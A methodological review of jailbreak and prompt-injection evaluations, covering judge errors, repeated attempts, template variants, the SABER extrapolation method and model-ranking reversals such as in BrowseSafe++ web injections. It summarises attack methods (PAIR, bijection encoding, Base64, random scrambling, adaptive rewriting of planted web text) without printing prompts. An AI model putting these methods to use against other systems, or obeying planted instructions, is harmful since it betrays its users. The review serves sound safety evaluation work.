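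Changing the number of attempts can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, a nested science-fiction template, with a method that repeatedly rewrites the request. In their first test on Vicuna 7B, DeepInception got one answer per request and the rewriting method could get up to 25. Rewriting led 64% to 32%. When each could get up to five answers, DeepInception led 66% to 16%. The second test also cut the rewriting method's starting points from five to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

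### Chance in the judge

A judge model also picks its words partly at random unless its temperature is zero, so it can give different verdicts on the same text. Larsen measured this using requests to which a target model had given exactly the same answer five times. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature, gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 such requests when the target was Llama 3.1 8B and for 9 of 154 when it was Qwen 2.5 7B. So a judge that labels one model's answers consistently may be less consistent on another's.

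Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) report much larger effects in *The Great Pretender*. They tested four attacks on five open models, with two sizes of Llama Guard 3 as judges. Usually a single harmful verdict counts as a success. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row, the attack success rate fell by 12 to 24 points in all eleven combinations tested. For PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps revising its prompts to another, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

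With the judge's temperature at zero, the attack success rate (ASR) did not fall, because the judge repeated its first verdict every time. Randomness in the judge's verdicts therefore caused the whole drop. For another attack, Crescendo, raising the judge's temperature from zero to 1.0 under the ten-verdict rule cut the ASR from 86% to 32%.

The data from Monteuuis and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that a single verdict inflates the ASR. Their stricter rule requires a verdict of success every time, so it would lower the ASR even if single verdicts were right on average. The drop shows that many answers were borderline for these judges, but only a human check could show which verdicts were correct. Setting a judge's temperature to zero makes its verdicts consistent, but they can still be wrong.

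The study was also very small. The main text describes a set of ten requests, so one changed outcome moves the ASR of a single run by ten points. The appendix gives 1,000 requests, but the four ASRs quoted above are all multiples of 2%, as ten requests with five runs each would produce. The size of the drops is therefore uncertain, but the paper's ranking of three attacks did not change under the stricter rule.

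### When a template changes how answers look

Random mistakes by the judge partly average out over many requests, but mistakes that depend on the style of an answer do not. If one template makes the model write stories, and the judge scores stories incorrectly, adding more requests only makes the wrong result look more precise.

Nguyen and colleagues report the most extreme example. One of their attacks translates a request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, translates the answers back into English, and keeps the highest-scoring one. They scored this attack and seven others in three ways: a search for refusal phrases, a small trained classifier, and the language model Qwen3-30B given written criteria. The table shows the ASRs of three attacks, combined over three target models.

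| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation ranked first of the eight attacks by the first two methods and last by the third. This may be because 31 of Vicuna's 50 answers only translated the request back into English. The model probably handled the prompt as a translation task. These answers contained no refusal phrase, but they didn't help with the request.

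In this case the model judge was clearly closer to the truth than the phrase search, but no one checked it systematically against human labels, so this doesn't show that it is reliable in general. It counted all 50 persuasion attacks on Vicuna as successful, while the classifier counted nine. The judge, Qwen3-30B, had also written the persuasion prompts, so it was not independent of the attack. The three methods also differed in how they selected among multiple answers to a request, which adds to the gaps between their results.

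*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of style by keeping the content of the answers the same. A language model rewrote 100 model answers, half of which people had labelled harmful, as bullet points, news reports or stories. New human labels agreed with the old ones for at least 99% of the answers in each style. The judges' verdicts changed more. This table, calculated from the paper's published error rates, shows how many of the 100 answers each judge counted as harmful. The correct number is 50 in both columns.

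| Judge | Original answers | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 55 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 30 | 17 |
| WildGuard | 55 | 47 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54 | 58 |

Three of the judges counted fewer answers as harmful when they were written as stories, while Llama Guard 3 counted slightly more. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges.

Even a small rewording of a response can change a judge's score. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) studied guard models, which companies use to filter unsafe answers and researchers often use as judges. One guard model gave an apologetic refusal a safety score of 0.98 out of 1, but gave another refusal, which mentioned "unsafe conversations", a score of 0.41, low enough to label it unsafe.

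They then paraphrased a large set of answers and scored them with six guard models. Among answers that originally scored at least 0.75, fewer than 1% had their label changed by at least one paraphrase. Depending on the guard model, this share was 24% to 83% for answers that scored between 0.25 and 0.75, and 36% to 75% for those that scored 0.25 or less. The labels of plain refusals are thus fairly stable under paraphrasing, but those of the harmful and borderline answers that determine an ASR are not.

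Pinneri and Louizos took answers that had seemed clearly safe and rewrote them in unusual styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. The larger Llama Guard changed its label for 6% of these answers, and the larger Granite Guardian for 19%. Role-play templates often include instructions to answer in styles like these. The rates are uncertain because a small language model wrote the main set of paraphrases and also checked that they kept their meaning.

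### How judge errors create a false difference

Chouldechova and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of judge errors on a one-shot ASR. Let α be the true success rate. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured ASR is

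TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The results from Eiras and colleagues supply realistic numbers. HarmBench's judge had a TPR of 0.88 and an FPR of 0.22 on the original answers. On the stories, the TPR was 0.64 and the FPR was 0.14. Suppose template A produces plain answers, template B produces stories, and both truly succeed on half the requests. The measured ASRs would be

A: 0.88 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.5 = 55%

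B: 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.5 = 39%.

The tester would see a 16-point advantage for A that doesn't exist. The error can also hide a real difference or reverse it. If B truly succeeded on 60% of requests, its measured ASR would be 44%, so the stronger template would look 11 points weaker. B would need a true rate of 82% for its measured ASR to match A's.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely work. If both templates had a true success rate of 10%, this judge would report 29% for A and 19% for B. Most of the reported successes would be false positives, and the whole difference between the templates would come from judge error.

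A judge can cause this problem even if it is equally accurate on both sets of answers. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is right 80% of the time on two models that both have a true rate of 50%. It reports 60% for one and 46% for the other, because it makes more false positives on the first and more false negatives on the second. The same can happen with two templates, so a single accuracy figure for a judge can't show that a comparison is fair.

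The calculation for templates A and B relies on error rates from only 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. It also assumes that the template changes only style, but a real storytelling template may make the model leave out details or add fictional ones. The size of the false difference would vary from test to test.

### Judges tested on real attacks

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open models gave to plain requests and to several kinds of attack. They compared four automatic judges against these labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy depended on both the attack and the target model. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and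 58% of the time for Gemma 27B.

The title's comparison with a coin flip applies only to difficult cases. To save effort, the team had people label only answers that another judge, StrongREJECT, had marked as harmful. This removed nearly all the obvious refusals, which judges usually get right. On the more ordinary set that Eiras and colleagues used, Llama Guard 3 was right 92% of the time.

The labels do show how often StrongREJECT raised a false alarm. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers (22%) harmful. The paper prints 78% beside the 1,437, apparently by mistake, since it also says that labels became rarer as the level of harm rose. The share is not an estimate for jailbreak tests in general, because the mix of attacks was not meant to be typical.

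A judge's false positives add up when an attack makes many attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge with a false-positive rate of 1% would count about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts each, even if every answer were harmless. This assumes that the errors are independent. Best-of-N is especially prone to this problem, since it made up to 10,000 attempts per request in the study by Schwinn and colleagues.

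In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest ASR of all the attacks according to the automatic judge, but the lowest after a correction for false positives. The correction multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of its reported successes that people confirmed. It ignores real successes that the judge missed. It may also lower Best-of-N's ASR too much, because a request with several flagged answers has several chances to contain a real success. The judge clearly inflated Best-of-N's ASR, but the corrected ranking is less certain.

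Judges also disagree about particular attacks in larger datasets without human labels. Beyer and colleagues scored 5.27 million answers with two popular judges, HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's, and the results differed by up to 25% for some attacks.

Beyer and colleagues also found a case where an apparent difference between two models disappeared when people labeled the answers. In an OpenAI study, an automatic judge rated about 88% of the answers from the company's o1 to 313 harmful requests as safe, compared with 79% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Beyer and colleagues estimated these figures from a chart and found the difference statistically significant. When people checked the answers, the figures were 92% and 90%, a gap that chance could easily explain.

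### Controls that isolate wording

To attribute a difference to wording, a tester has to hold everything else constant, including the requests, the system prompt, the temperature and the limit on answer length. The tester should also run each template more than once to measure how much the results vary when the wording stays the same. If switching from template A to template B changes the outcome of no more requests than rerunning A does, there is no evidence that the wording affected individual requests.

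For average rates, the tester should compare the templates request by request. Suppose template A broke 50 of 100 requests and template B broke 40. If 12 requests broke only under A and 2 only under B, a split this uneven would arise by chance about 1% of the time. If 30 broke only under A and 20 only under B, the ASRs would be the same, but chance would produce such a split about 20% of the time. Readers can check this only if the tester publishes the outcome of each request under each template.

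Each template also needs the same number of attempts and the same rule for combining them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unaltered requests that number of attempts too. For an attack with five attempts per request, this means running a baseline of five attempts with no attack, along with the usual baseline of one. The difference between the two baselines shows the effect of repetition alone.

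Even when two methods draw the same number of answers, one may use far more computation. GCG, for example, tests thousands of candidate strings before it draws its final answer. Beyer and colleagues therefore suggest comparing attacks at the same total computation, or comparing the computation needed to reach the same success rate. This hardly matters for fixed templates, since each attempt uses roughly the same amount.

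Finally, people need to check the judge separately for each template. Beyer and colleagues suggest reading about 100 answers for every new attack. The sample should include answers the judge marked as refusals, because checking only the reported successes can't reveal the ones the judge missed. Ideally, the readers should not know which template produced each answer.

Adding more automatic judges is a weaker safeguard. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their judges agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes most of its random variation but can't correct a bias against a particular style. Some randomness may also remain. When Monteuuis and colleagues repeatedly sent Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same harmless prompts at temperature zero, its answers matched exactly only 58.5% of the time.

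Once a human check has estimated the judge's error rates for a template, the tester can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

α = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example with plain answers and stories, this gives (0.55 − 0.22) / (0.88 − 0.22) = 50% for A and (0.39 − 0.14) / (0.64 − 0.14) = 50% for B, so the false difference disappears.

The correction's accuracy depends on the human check. If only 10 of the 100 answers are real successes, the TPR is estimated from just those 10. If the judge barely separates harmful answers from harmless ones, TPR − FPR is close to zero, and a small error in either rate can cause a large error in the result. The tester then needs a better judge, or people to label all the answers.

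## The average template, the best template and all templates together

Suppose a team has tested several templates on one model, giving each the same number of attempts and checking the judge by hand. It now has an attack success rate (ASR) for each template, and the model's developer wants to know how to respond. The team can report the mean ASR, the highest ASR, or the union, which is the share of requests for which at least one template succeeded.

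Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) argue in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* that papers on jailbreaks should publish all three. Most attacks require choosing settings, and papers usually report results for only a few choices. One of their examples is CodeAttack, a 2024 attack that disguises requests as programming tasks. Against Claude 2, it had an ASR of 24% when the code was in Python and 74% when it was in Go.

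### Three templates for one attack

In their first experiment, Maple and colleagues used PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps revising its prompts to the target model. They took 100 requests from HarmBench, in proportion to the benchmark's seven categories of harm, and allowed one, two or three rounds. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the prompts, and HarmBench's judge scored the answers. The targets were two small open models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 0.6B.

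PAIR has three templates: role play, logical appeal and authority endorsement. Each is an instruction to the attacking model about what kind of persuasion to use, so the target model never sees it. Because the attacking model writes new text for every request, these templates constrain the prompt less than a fixed text with a slot does. Running one twice can produce two quite different prompts.

| PAIR template | Mistral 7B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | Qwen3 0.6B, 1 round | 2 rounds | 3 rounds |
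|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 19% | 42% | 53% | 28% | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 17% | 31% | 55% | 31% | 56% | 64% |
| Authority endorsement | 24% | 47% | 69% | 35% | 61% | 75% |
| Mean | 20% | 40% | 59% | 31% | 57% | 67% |
| Union | 48% | 75% | 88% | 66% | 88% | 93% |

If Mistral's developer trained it to refuse every prompt that authority endorsement produces, the best rate with three rounds would fall only from 69% to 55%, because an attacker could switch to logical appeal. The mean would fall further, from 59% to 36%. The union would be between 55% and 88%, depending on how much the successes of the other two templates overlap.

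A developer who tracked only the mean would think the patch had removed about two-fifths of the problem, but an attacker who knew the other templates would notice a smaller change. The mean is more useful for judging broad changes, such as new safety training, that should weaken every template.

The union of all templates' successes shows the developer which requests need attention. Of the 88 requests that broke within three rounds, 19 never broke under authority endorsement, the strongest template, so a developer who studied only that template's successes would miss them.

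### VSM and UC

Maple and colleagues propose two measures to publish alongside the best ASR. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) is the gap between the best and the mean ASR, as a share of the best:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is zero when every variant works equally well and approaches 1 when one variant works and a long list of others fails. Union Coverage (UC) is the union as a share of all the requests tested:

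UC = (requests broken by at least one variant) / (all requests).

For PAIR, they counted each combination of a template and a number of rounds as a variant, which makes nine per target model. On Mistral 7B, the best ASR is 69% and the mean of all nine is 39.7%, so

VSM = (69 − 39.7) / 69 = 0.425, and UC = 88 / 100 = 88%.

On Qwen3 0.6B, the best is 75% and the mean is 51.6%, giving a VSM of 0.312 and a UC of 93%.

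Most of the VSM of 0.425 seems to come from the number of rounds. The UC over all nine variants is the same as the union of the three-round variants alone, as it would be if the three-round runs continued the shorter ones. In that case, six of the nine variants are the same attacks stopped early. With only the three-round variants, the mean is 59% and the VSM falls to 0.145, so the choice of template mattered much less than the original VSM suggests.

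### Are the templates complementary?

The union of all templates scored 18 to 31 points higher than the best single template, depending on the model and the number of rounds. Maple and colleagues conclude that different templates succeed on different requests.

A gap of this kind would appear even if the templates had no special relationship. Suppose that knowing a request broke under one template said nothing about whether it would break under another. With the one-round rates for Mistral, the expected union would be

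1 − (0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76) = 48.9%.

The experiment's result was 48%. Maple and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the last two columns of the next table are new calculations from their published rates.

| Target model and rounds | Best template | Union found | Union if independent | Most that three runs of the best template could average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 1 | 24% | 48% | 48.9% | 56.1% |
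| Mistral 7B, 2 | 47% | 75% | 78.8% | 85.1% |
| Mistral 7B, 3 | 69% | 88% | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1 | 35% | 66% | 67.7% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 2 | 61% | 88% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 3 | 75% | 93% | 96.5% | 98.4% |

All six unions are slightly lower than independence predicts, and on both models the shortfall is larger with two or three rounds than with one. Some requests were probably hard for every template. With three rounds on Mistral, all three templates failed on 12 requests, compared with about 7 expected under independence. If each template had been especially good at what the others missed, the unions would have been higher than independence predicts. On Mistral with one round, the union could have reached 60% if no request had broken under more than one template.

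The templates broke different requests, but three runs of the same template might have done so too, and the experiment did not include that control. Three runs of authority endorsement with one round each would break 24% of the requests if each request either broke every time or never broke. They would break 56.1% if every request had the same 24% chance of breaking in each run. The union for three different templates was 48%, which lies between these limits, and the other five unions also lie between theirs.

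If repetition explains the whole gain from using all the templates together, a limit on repeated attempts would help the developer about as much against three templates as against one. If variety explains it, the developer also needs to train the model on more kinds of persuasion. Repetition alone got models to comply with many requests in the tests by Chouldechova and colleagues and by Nguyen and colleagues, so it is a serious rival explanation here.

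### An encoding attack that worked best without encoding

The second experiment used bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target model a substitute alphabet through examples and then sends the harmful request in that alphabet. Maple and colleagues varied how many of the 26 letters stayed unchanged and how many teaching examples came before the request. They tried six values of each, which made 36 settings, and sent the same 100 requests once under each setting, which gave 3,600 answers per model.

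| Target model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

On Mistral, the best setting did about five times as well as the average one, and each request succeeded under at least one setting. Maple and colleagues take this as evidence that a single headline rate can exaggerate an attack's typical strength and still understate how many requests are at risk.

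However, on all three models the best setting left all 26 letters unchanged, so the highest ASRs for this encoding attack came from requests in ordinary English. Among the 30 settings that changed letters, the best ASR on Mistral was 28% and the mean was 6%.

Without any encoding, the ASR ranged from 49% with ten teaching examples to 81% with one, so the number of examples made a difference. But the paper reports no baseline for the plain requests without examples. Mistral 7B might have complied with many of them anyway, in which case the 81% would be weak evidence that the attack works. Without that baseline, a reader also can't tell whether the single example raised the ASR or the extra ones lowered it.

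### How the list of variants changes the result

Both measures depend on which variants the tester lists. On Mistral, 15 of the 36 settings had an ASR of exactly zero, and each one lowers the mean. The next table shows both measures recalculated for shorter lists, using the paper's full grid of results.

| Settings included | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
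| The 21 that ever worked | 81% | 27.3% | 0.66 | 100% |
| The 6 with no letters changed | 81% | 65.7% | 0.19 | 95% |

The model, the requests and the best setting are the same in all three rows. A team could make its attack look consistent by leaving out weak settings, and a critic could make it look erratic by adding more. Even an honest tester has to decide whether to list a setting that never works. An attacker would soon stop using it, so the developer learns little about the danger from it.

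A high VSM is also easier to get from a long list. If only one of *n* variants works at all, VSM equals 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.67 for a list of three and 0.97 for a list of 36. VSM doesn't measure the size of the threat either. An attack with a best ASR of 1% and a mean of 0.2% has a VSM of 0.8, about the same as bijection learning on Mistral.

Adding a variant raises UC if it breaks a request that no earlier variant broke, and otherwise leaves UC unchanged. Each variant also gives the model another chance to fail and the judge another chance to make a mistake. False positives probably weren't a major problem here, because the judge flagged none of the 1,500 answers from Mistral's 15 failed settings, although answers to badly garbled requests may be unusually easy to dismiss.

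UC should therefore be reported with the number of variants the tester tried and the number of attempts each one got. Maple and colleagues ask authors to define the set of variants clearly, publish the ASR of each, and state how the mean is weighted. They weight every setting equally in their own experiments, which is simple but doesn't describe any particular attacker.

They answer two practical complaints. The first is that testing every setting costs too much, and they reply that researchers only need to report the settings they ran anyway. The second is that many papers already show how results vary with the settings, but those papers rarely report which requests succeeded under each setting, so readers can't calculate the union.

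### Does only the best case matter?

Maple and colleagues accept that the best ASR is meaningful and want to keep it, but they argue that it doesn't show whether an attack works under almost any setting or only after a long search. They add that it leaves out requests that only weaker variants break. This is their reply to critics who might object that security depends on the worst case, and that an average including ineffective attacks is irrelevant because attackers will use whatever works best.

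The second half of this reply is convincing. An attacker who can switch templates has no reason to stop after the best one fails, so the ASR for the union of all templates is closer to the worst case than the ASR of the best single template. The union is therefore worth reporting for readers who care mainly about worst cases.

The case for VSM is weaker. Maple and colleagues compare an attack with a best ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 to one with a best ASR of 50% and a VSM of 0.2. Their mean ASRs would be 16% and 40%. Someone who picks settings at random would do better with the second attack, but the first is more dangerous once someone publishes its best setting. VSM is useful for estimating how much searching an attacker would have to do, provided the listed settings resemble the ones an attacker would try, but it is of little use for judging the danger after the search is over.

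Some attackers get only one chance, for example because a failed attempt alerts the victim. Reliability matters more to them than the union, so the rule used by Monteuuis and colleagues, which counts a request only if every check succeeds, fits this case better. They also found that an attacker can select for reliability in advance. When their search kept only prompts that had succeeded ten times in a row, the share that later passed ten checks rose by 12 to 30 percentage points.

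### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

A persistent attacker may make thousands of attempts, which is more than most testers can run. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called SABER for estimating the result of that many attempts from a smaller test.

If we simply put each request's success rate over, say, 100 attempts into the formula for repeated attempts, we underestimate the risk from requests that never succeeded in that small test. Their measured rate is zero, so the formula gives them no chance of succeeding, however many attempts are made. But a request that succeeds on average once in 500 attempts will usually fail all of the first 100, and has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000.

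SABER instead estimates how the chance of success varies across the whole set of requests. It assumes that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers. Call them *a* and *b*. The tester tries each request *n* times, counts the successes, and finds the *a* and *b* that make those counts most likely. For a large number of attempts *N*, the share of requests still unbroken is then roughly proportional to *N*^(−*a*). Starting from the measured result after *n* attempts, the prediction is

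ASR after *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − ASR after *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)^*a*.

The value of *a* controls how fast persistence pays off. Going from 100 attempts to 1,000 multiplies the unbroken share by 0.1^*a*. That is 0.69 when *a* is 0.16 and 0.43 when *a* is 0.37. (One passage in the paper has this backwards, with a small *a* meaning faster growth, but the formula is clear.)

Those two values come from attacks on GPT-4.1 mini. One attack used a trained model to write strings of text that weaken refusals, and the other scrambled letters and capitals at random. The fitted curves imply that after one attempt, the trained model succeeds on about 27% of requests and scrambling on about 15%. Scrambling overtook the trained model by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts it succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained model.

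Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. To find the true answers, they made 10,000 attempts per request for each of the 12 combinations. With 100 attempts per request, SABER's predictions for 1,000 attempts were off by an average of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the simple approach. For one attack, with only ten attempts per request, SABER predicted 93.1% after 50 attempts, and the true figure was 93.3%.

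The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to break 95% of the requests. In three examples, starting from 200 attempts per request, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

One of the fitted curves can roughly stand in for the control missing from the PAIR experiment. Jailbreak-R1, the third attack in the SABER study, also uses a model to rewrite requests. Its curve for GPT-4.1 mini implies an ASR of 20% after one attempt and 43% after three. With one round on Mistral, the PAIR templates averaged 20%, and the ASR was 48% when a success with any of the three counted. The attacks and target models differ, so the comparison proves little, but it suggests that repetition could account for most of the gain from using three templates.

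### Where the fitted curve can fail

A Beta distribution gives every request some chance of breaking, so the predicted ASR approaches 100% as attempts increase. But some requests may never break, for instance because a filter blocks them every time. Feng and colleagues offer a version of the formula in which a fixed share of requests is unbreakable, so the curve levels off below 100%. That share is difficult to estimate because, in a test of 100 attempts, an unbreakable request looks the same as one that breaks once in 10,000.

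The Beta curve passed the statistical checks for fit in nine of the 12 combinations. In the other three, the results were borderline or too many requests had rates near 0% or 100%. The predictions for those three were still fairly accurate, although one was 6 points too low. The method's remaining errors were more often underestimates than overestimates, and underestimates are worse in a safety test.

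The judge's mistakes also affect the prediction. Feng and colleagues used the same judges to score the small samples and to calculate the true answers, so their 1.66-point error doesn't account for any false positives the judges made, which add up over 1,000 attempts.

Finally, the formula assumes that every attempt is an independent draw from the same process. An attacker who learns from refusals would do better than predicted, and a company that suspends suspicious accounts would end the attack early. The formula also cannot predict the effect of a new kind of template. A tester could apply it to templates by drawing one at random from a large pool for each attempt, but the prediction would hold only for that pool.

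The study used one benchmark and two fairly weak models because running the attacks on leading models would have cost too much. Attacks on leading models succeed so rarely that 100 attempts per request might produce almost no successes to fit a curve to.

### How system cards report repeated attempts

Some developers now publish results for different numbers of attempts. Anthropic did this in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which covers prompt injection against an agent that operates a computer through its screen. VentureBeat reported that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and that the success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

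If every scenario had been equally easy to attack, a success rate of 17.8% would have broken all of them well before the 200th attempt. Some evidently were never broken, as in the version of SABER with unbreakable requests. The two later percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's later tests used 14 computer-use scenarios. If the February test also used 14, the safeguards reduced the number of scenarios broken after 200 attempts by three.

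Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 also reports results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The benchmark contains 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan chose from public competitions because they worked on several models. An attacker's estimated chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after ten and 1.0% after fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%.

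The figures for Fable 5.1 rest on five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, so one or two more successes would have changed them noticeably. In 23% of the runs, a safety filter redirected the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered instead. The figures are useful to users because they describe the product as users encounter it, but they don't measure the new model alone.

Anthropic also added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark for this card, after dropping some older models that the competitions had targeted. Scores from an earlier version therefore measure something slightly different, even for the same model and number of attempts.

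For coding agents, the card again gives results per attempt and per scenario, with 200 attempts at each scenario. A scenario counts as broken if any attempt succeeds, and the attempts can differ in wording because Gray Swan's automated attacker can change its text between them. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking against two versions of the attacker.

| Attacker | Extra safeguard | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken |
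|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Off | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Older version | On | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger version | Off | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger version | On | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

Against the older attacker, both measures show that the safeguard helped. Against the stronger one, it cut the success rate per attempt by four-fifths, but the union doesn't show this because all 40 scenarios broke with or without the safeguard. The reduction would help a great deal against an attacker with one attempt but very little against one with 200. If each attempt had an 18% chance of success in every scenario, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed at least once about 87% of the time. The card doesn't give the coding results after ten attempts, which would show how much the safeguard protects against an attacker who makes only a few attempts.

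## When the choice of template changes which model looks safer

A company choosing between two models can test both with the same templates to see which is harder to attack. One model will usually have a lower attack success rate (ASR), but the other might have had the lower rate with different templates.

### Templates that change the order

These invented ASRs show two ways in which a change of template can affect a comparison.

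| | Template A | Template B | Template C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Model Y | 20% | 40% | 15% |

Switching from template A to template B raises both models' ASRs by 20 points, so X stays 10 points safer than Y. Templates A and B differ only in their template effect, meaning how far each raises or lowers the ASR on average across models. Switching from A to C raises X's ASR by 20 points but lowers Y's by 5. The part of a template's effect that differs from one model to another is the template-by-model interaction. Between A and C it is

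(30 − 10) − (15 − 20) = 25 points.

That is enough to turn X's 10-point lead into a 15-point deficit. An interaction of 5 points would only have halved the lead. Reversals therefore happen most easily between models whose scores were already close, and those reversals matter least.

A template can produce an interaction in percentage points even when it shifts every model's log-odds of compliance by the same amount. If it adds 2 to the log-odds, an ASR of 1% rises to 7% and an ASR of 10% rises to 45%, so the gap grows from 9 points to 38. A uniform shift like this can never reverse the models' order, so a reversal too large to be chance is good evidence that the models react differently to the template.

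Many comparisons between models give the same result when the templates change. In the leaderboard by Timm and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Grok 4.5 against both the random and the expert variants.

### A reversal between two small models

The IBM experiments, which switched parts of the prompt on and off, showed a clear reversal in which model looked safer. Machado and colleagues sent each model 520 harmful requests, once in plain text and once in Base64, and kept the rest of the prompt the same.

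| Target model | Plain request | Base64 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9% | 24% |
| Zephyr 7B (DPO) | 20% | 12% |

Llama 2 looks safer than Zephyr on the plain requests but less safe under Base64. The paper prints Llama 2's 9% as "0.09", but another table gives 9% for the same condition, and the two models would rank the same either way. With 520 requests per model, chance is very unlikely to explain either gap.

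Zephyr may just have been worse than Llama 2 at decoding Base64, in which case the judge recorded a lack of ability as safety.

The second judge, Llama Guard, doesn't confirm the reversal. Under its scoring, Llama 2 has the lower ASR with both plain and Base64 requests. Its figures are also inconsistent, since Zephyr's ASR under the same Base64 set-up is 0.9% in two tables and 61% in a third. The reversal therefore depends on the main judge being right.

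Changing parts of the prompt other than the attack can also reverse which model looks safer. Under emotional blackmail, removing the instruction on how to open the answer lowered Vicuna's attack success rate from 57% to 5% and raised Zephyr's, so Vicuna went from looking less safe than Zephyr to looking safer. Removing the instruction had also reversed their order with adversarial tokens.

### How often the order changes

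Two models chosen after seeing the results can show that reversals happen, but not how common they are. Sakib and colleagues counted reversals for prompt injection. They planted identical text in either a tool's output or its description, and ranked 13 models by attack success rate for each placement. Of the 78 pairs of models, 35 (45%) changed order between the two rankings, compared with the roughly half expected if the rankings were unrelated.

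These were mostly not due to chance. The team used three of AgentDojo's four settings to predict which place would be riskier for each model in the fourth. The predictions were right in 77% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The 45% figure somewhat overstates the problem because it counts a one-point reversal the same as a fifty-point one. It also applies only to an attacker who can use just one of the two places. When the team compared the tool-output ranking with a ranking based on the place where each model did worse, only 15 pairs (19%) changed order. The experiment varied placement and kept the wording fixed, so it can't show how often a new phrasing would reorder the models.

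### The same text for everyone, then a rewrite for each

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after an attacker adapted the text. Their benchmark contains 38,675 web pages with planted instructions. Most of the instructions came from real websites that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026.

In the attack test, seven models acted as browser agents on 1,024 sampled tasks. Each agent first saw the original planted text. If the attack failed, one language model reviewed the agent's actions, and another used that feedback to revise the planted text. The revision could change the text's wording, formatting or placement, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The agent then started again from the same point, for up to 64 attempts in total.

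| Target model | Original text, one attempt | With rewriting, up to 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% |

GPT-5.5 looked safest against the original text, with 5 successful attacks to Sonnet 5's 21. A split that uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. With rewriting, the attacker succeeded on 668 tasks against GPT-5.5 and 314 against Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 also overtook Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2 in the safety ranking. Four other pairs of models changed order, but the models in each pair ended up within three points of each other.

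The new order of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 held for both kinds of goal in the test. When the attacker only wanted to change the agent's answer, the ASRs were 81% for GPT-5.5 and 41% for Sonnet 5. When the attacker wanted the agent to change something in its environment, such as a file or message, the ASRs were 29% and 8%.

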